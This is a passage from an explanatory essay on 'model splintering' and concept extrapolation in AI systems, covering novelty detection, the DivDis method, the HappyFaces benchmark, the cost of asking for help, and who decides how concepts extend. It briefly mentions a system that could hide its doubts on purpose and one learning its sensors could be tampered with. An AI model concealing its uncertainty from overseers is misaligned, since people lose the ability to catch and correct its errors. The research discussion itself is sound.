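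This objection is largely right for image classifiers. A model that has seen only black cats and white dogs will misclassify white cats, and the usual vocabulary describes that failure well. But splintering also covers changes in the system itself. Even when its inputs stay much the same, a system can learn that someone could tamper with its sensors, and its old goal then has more than one possible meaning. Robustness researchers also usually assume that the new case has a correct label, which the teddies don't have yet.

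### Noticing the change

Before a system can ask for help or hold back, it needs a sign that the case is unusual. One common method scores each input by how much it differs from the training data. Suppose the resting pulse on the ward averages 75 with a standard deviation of 10. A patient with a pulse of 120 is 4.5 standard deviations away, so the monitor flags her. It may also flag a new camera angle that makes no difference. But it misses a paralysed patient with an ordinary pulse, because her face looks like a sleeping patient's.

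Another method is to train several models and look for inputs on which they disagree. This can catch a familiar-looking input that the models interpret differently, and it ignores novelty that doesn't affect their answers. As with ensembles of reward models, though, it can't reveal a mistake that all the models share.

Neither method can identify a patient whose relaxant is missing from the record. Both calculate a number from the recorded signs $X$, so a paralysed patient and a sleeping one with the same $X$ get the same number, whatever the formula. A series of patients can reveal more. With the figures used earlier, 34% of ward patients grimace, so the chance of ten in a row without a grimace is $0.66^{10}$, or 1.6%. From such a run, the hospital could infer that something had probably changed, but not what. If nobody in the unit were in pain, for example, the chance of the same run would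 be $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. A change in a hidden variable that left the overall mix of signs the same would not show up in the series.

A written description can leave out the crucial fact in the same way. In a well-known story, Plato defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. Armstrong described the scene to a recent language model, Claude Fable 5, as Diogenes gripping a small pale fellow by the neck and arguing that he was too stupid to be human. The model identified the resemblance to the story but still classified the fellow as human. This was one informal trial, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

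Benjamin Plaut, Trinh and their collaborators tested ways of detecting unfamiliar inputs in the CoinRun and maze games. Sophisticated detectors did worse than a simple rule that had the agent ask for help after working on a level for a while without solving it. Moving the coin hardly changes the picture on the screen but does change how the level goes. The rule depends on failure being visible, though, and a paralysed patient whose pain goes untreated may show no sign of it.

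Armstrong's formal account of splintering suggests checking the goal as well as the inputs. Let $R$ be a reward defined on a system's old features, and let $q$ translate a situation back into the old description by dropping any new features. A new reward $R^*$ is a *refactoring* of $R$ if

$$R^*(e)=R(q(e))$$

for every familiar situation $e$. Roughly, the reward has splintered if two simple refactorings disagree about something that can now occur. Suppose every cube in training was red, every egg was blue, and the reward counted red objects. Once the system also represents shape, "count red objects" and "count cubes" are both refactorings, and they disagree about a red egg.

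The definition needs the word "simple". Without it, "count red objects, except this one" would also qualify, and every reward would be splintering all the time. Armstrong's definition does not specify how to measure simplicity or how large a disagreement has to be.

The system also has to compare its new model with the original training situation, not with its most recent model. Suppose it could see only colour when training ended, and it went on counting red objects. By the time it learned to see shape, red would look like the settled goal, even though the training data never ruled out cubes.

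### Listing the readings that fit

Once the designers suspect a splintering, they need a list of the goals or concepts that fit the training data. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, produce such a list with a method called DivDis. It trains one network with several "heads", which are separate classifiers on top of shared layers. It also needs unlabelled data from the new setting, such as recordings from intensive care without any pain ratings. The objective is

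$$\sum_i\bigl[C_i+\beta B_i\bigr]+\alpha\sum_{i\ne j}I_{ij}.$$

$C_i$ is the usual classification loss for head $i$, so every head has to fit the labelled data. $I_{ij}$ is the *mutual information* between two heads' answers on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. $B_i$ penalizes a head for giving nearly every new case the same label, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the weights.

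Rewarding disagreement alone would not work. On the new recordings, one head could output "pain" when the face is tense and another could output the reverse, so they would disagree about every patient while using the same feature. If each head outputs "pain" for half the patients, the mutual information between their outputs is $\ln 2\approx0.69$ whether they always agree or always disagree. It is zero only if one head's output does not help predict the other's.

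Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures, after removing every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from the training data. The background then predicted the label perfectly. They measured each method's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background. DivDis with two heads scored 82.4%, while an ordinary ensemble of two models scored 34.8%. Using extra labels to pick the better model in the ensemble raised the score only to 36.0%. Separately trained models all tend to learn the simplest feature, so the ensemble probably contained no good bird classifier.

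DivDis chooses a head using labels for the images on which the heads differ most. With four such labels, it outperformed two fine-tuning methods that used 128. In another test, on tumour images from a hospital that was not in the labelled data, it was 90.4% accurate, compared with 86.7% for the best of the other methods.

DivDis did less well on the original version of CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the confound is imperfect. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, while another method, JTT, reached 81.1% when its developers could tune it using labels for the confound. When both methods were tuned on average accuracy instead, JTT fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%. DivDis is therefore most useful when nobody has labelled the confound, which is also when designers are least likely to know about it.

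Aligned AI's HappyFaces test requires an algorithm to find both properties that fit its training labels. In the labelled images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it and every other face has "SAD". The unlabelled images include all four combinations of expression and text. The algorithm has to return one classifier for expressions and one for text, without being told which combination each unlabelled image shows. Two classifiers that both rely on the text would average 75% on a balanced set, so only scores above that indicate success.

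The test is hardest when few of the unlabelled images have a mismatched face and word. DivDis tends to perform best when about half are mismatched. Aligned AI reported that its own method, unpublished at the time, scored 92.5% when 10% of the images were mismatched, and averaged 0.903 on a scale where 1 is perfect across mismatch rates from 0% to 30%.

The DivDis objective helps explain the difficulty, because it can penalise the correct pair of classifiers. Suppose the word and the expression agree in 90% of the unlabelled images, and both labels are equally common. A perfect text reader and a perfect expression reader then have a mutual information of about 0.37 nats, which training penalises. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* finds that methods of this kind are highly sensitive to the distribution of the unlabelled data. *ACE and Diverse Generalization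 via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a newer method for perfect confounds, which also learns a set of concepts instead of one. Armstrong's group says that in one demonstration ACE distinguished smiles from frowns even though a red or blue bar, much easier to learn, had accompanied each expression.

Holtman thought HappyFaces looked more like a clustering problem than a problem of unfamiliar inputs. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four groups, find the two that match the labelled images, and assign the other two in either of the two possible ways. Aligned AI replied that the test was a toy version of a tool that would help engineers notice and correct splintering in systems already in use. Holtman accepted that description, which explains why a company would want a solution but doesn't change what kind of problem the test is.

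The training data alone do not determine how many readings there are. Armstrong gave Filan the example of a picture with one zero above another, labelled "zero", and a similar picture of two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve of either digit would classify the pictures just as well. Unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one show that the top and bottom digits can differ. Pictures that mixed the left and right halves of digits would suggest a different set of features.

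In the hospital example, recordings where the face and the pulse disagree could produce one head that tracks the face and another that tracks the pulse. But if a paralysed patient's pain leaves no trace in the recordings, no head can track it. Armstrong thinks that getting the right reading onto the list of candidates is harder than choosing it from the list.

### When a question is worth its price

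Suppose a paralysed patient's face looks comfortable and other signs are unclear. As before, the true probability that she is in pain is 30%. On a scale for comparing harms, staff rate leaving her in pain at 100 and giving an unnecessary painkiller at 20. They rate calling a specialist at 5, because it takes the specialist away from other patients.

| What the monitor does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
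| Recommends no painkiller | 30 |
| Recommends a painkiller | 14 |
| Asks a specialist who is right 90% of the time, and follows the answer | 9.4 |
| Asks someone who judges only by the still face, and follows the answer | 35 |

If the monitor asks the specialist, the expected cost of mistakes is $0.3\times0.1\times100+0.7\times0.1\times20=4.4$, and the call adds 5, for a total of 9.4. The lowest expected cost without asking is 14, so asking is worthwhile as long as the call adds less than 9.6. An answer from someone who sees only the face has no value, and following it has more than twice the expected cost of recommending a painkiller without asking.

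This calculation uses the true probability. A monitor trained on the ward would estimate the probability at 4.5%, so it would calculate an expected loss of only 4.5 from recommending no painkiller. That is less than the loss from calling the specialist, so it wouldn't call the specialist, who could have corrected its overconfident estimate.

A question about the concept can be worth more than one about a single patient. Suppose the monitor asks once whether a still face is evidence of comfort in someone who has had a relaxant, and learns that it isn't. It then recommends painkillers for these patients, which saves 16 per patient, or 800 over 50 patients. It still needs the drug chart to identify who has had a relaxant. The HappyFaces post similarly argues that one answer about an ambiguous image gives the algorithm information about its goal as well as about that image.

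The loss from abstaining depends on what staff do by default. It is 14 if they give every paralysed patient a painkiller unless advised otherwise, and 30 if they wait for an alarm. GIFT cannot abstain, so it would have to match the patient to some familiar case.

The monitor could also choose an action that is acceptable under every reading on the list. Armstrong suggests maximising a conservative mix such as $\log R_1+\log R_2$. Suppose an AI can't tell whether its goal is to make people happy or to make videos of happy people, and it has ten units of effort to divide between them. If $x$ units go to people, $\log x+\log(10-x)$ is highest at $x=5$. Half the effort goes into pointless videos, but people still benefit, whereas they would get nothing if the AI wrongly put all its effort into videos.

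The same formula gives a terrible answer if the readings are opposed. Suppose $R_1$ counts how many of ten patients are free of pain and $R_2$ counts how many are suffering. The mix is highest when five are suffering. Filan raised a version of this problem using the example of a person who wants a high bank balance. That goal could be extended to mean that the balance should always be high, or that it should be low once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. Armstrong replied that a sudden reversal would need some evidence in what the person says or does, and that he meant the mix as a placeholder, not a full method. Ruling out such reversals by hand seems reasonable, but it means the designers are already making some of the choices.

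Unlike the other options, extending the concept changes what the monitor does with later patients. This can save many future questions, but a bad extension repeats the same mistake. The hospital therefore has reason to wait for independent evidence, such as patients' later reports, before making a new rule permanent. In the meantime, it can ask about individual patients or rely on a safe default.

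### What recent work on caution has found

Most algorithms with proven guarantees learn by trying everything, which is safe only if they can recover from every mistake. Plaut, Stuart Russell and their colleagues have designed algorithms that ask a mentor for help instead. They prove that the algorithms' performance approaches the mentor's over time, while the share of decisions that require a question falls to zero. The total number of questions can still grow. If it grew with the square root of the number of decisions, for example, 10,000 decisions would require 100 questions and a million would require 1,000.

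These guarantees depend on having a mentor worth imitating. If the mentor is a nurse who judges by patients' faces, the monitor will eventually perform about as well as she does. The results also describe the long run, so the hospital can't use them to predict how the first few paralysed patients will fare.

Liaw and Plaut (2026) replace the mentor with a safe fallback, such as doing nothing, which may achieve little but never causes a catastrophe. Their algorithm reaches the best possible performance in the limit, though under stronger assumptions than the work with a mentor. Intensive care does not meet the requirement for a safe fallback, since leaving a patient alone can be harmful.

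Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri, Plaut and colleagues (2025) tested quitting as a safety measure for language models that act as agents. The agents tended to carry on even when there was danger. The researchers added a passage to the prompt saying that an agent could quit, and should do so if it couldn't rule out negative consequences. On a scale from 0 to 3, safety rose by 0.4 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. However, an agent has to detect a possible problem before it will quit, and the ward-trained monitor doesn't detect one.

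A rule for when to ask also needs probabilities that match how often the system is right. Plaut and colleagues found that language models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions are well calibrated after pre-training but not after fine-tuning for chat. The chat models' probabilities still help predict which answers are correct, so designers could use them to rank cases by doubt, but would need labelled examples to set the threshold for asking. Asking would not protect against a system that hides its doubts on purpose. Plaut accepts this, and proposes asking as part of training a system, not as a way to catch one that is already misaligned.

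### Who decides what the concept covers

Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't expressed in enough detail from preferences that are not fully defined. Asking people more questions can fill in the missing detail for the first kind. It helps less with the second, because their answers may depend on how they first heard about the case or which analogy they thought of first.

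| Case | Facts that would help | What people would still have to decide | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysed patient | Her drug record and what she reports later | How to weigh pain relief against side effects | The patient in advance, or her family and doctors |
| CO₂ detectors | Independent measurements of the air | Very little, if everyone meant the air | Engineers can correct the system |
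| Benefit to the shareholders | What the teddies are worth to them | How to weigh prestige and company against money | The shareholders |
| Making the teddies | Whether they can suffer, and what they prefer | Whether anyone should create or own them | Legislatures, after public debate |

The last column is a suggestion, and some rows are clearer than others. Shareholders can judge their own gains, but that gives them no authority over what happens to the teddies, who may have interests too. Franklin and colleagues observe that a significant part of parliaments' legal work is clarifying concepts when new situations arise. A legislature is slow, but unlike an AI company, it has some standing to choose between extensions of a concept on behalf of people who disagree.

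One way to check whether a dispute is about facts is to give everyone the same established facts and see whether they agree. If the staff agree once they see the drug chart, the dispute was about facts. If people still disagree about the teddies after learning everything scientists can tell them, or if their answers change with the order in which they hear the facts, more data will not settle the matter.

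For an older case, Armstrong imagines that Homer had programmed a machine to increase people's honour. The word has since come to cover reputation, personal integrity, chastity and vengeance, among other things, though people in cultures that valued honour probably felt that it was a single thing. Historians could explain how Homer's contemporaries used the word, but that would not settle which of these the machine should promote today.

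Armstrong would like advanced systems to extend values themselves, much as people do, rather than depend on asking people. He describes asking as a stopgap for systems much less capable than humans. But if people could reach different conclusions depending on which analogy came first, then whoever designs the method for extending values influences which conclusion the system reaches. Armstrong told Filan that even in HappyFaces, the idea that there are just two readings is a human judgement about which features matter.

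People can avoid some of these decisions by not creating the cases that require them. A company can hold off on making semi-sentient teddy bears while people consider how to treat them. A hospital can't postpone the decision when a patient has a prolonged disorder of consciousness. Staff may disagree about whether "pain" applies to her, but in the meantime they will either give her a painkiller or not.
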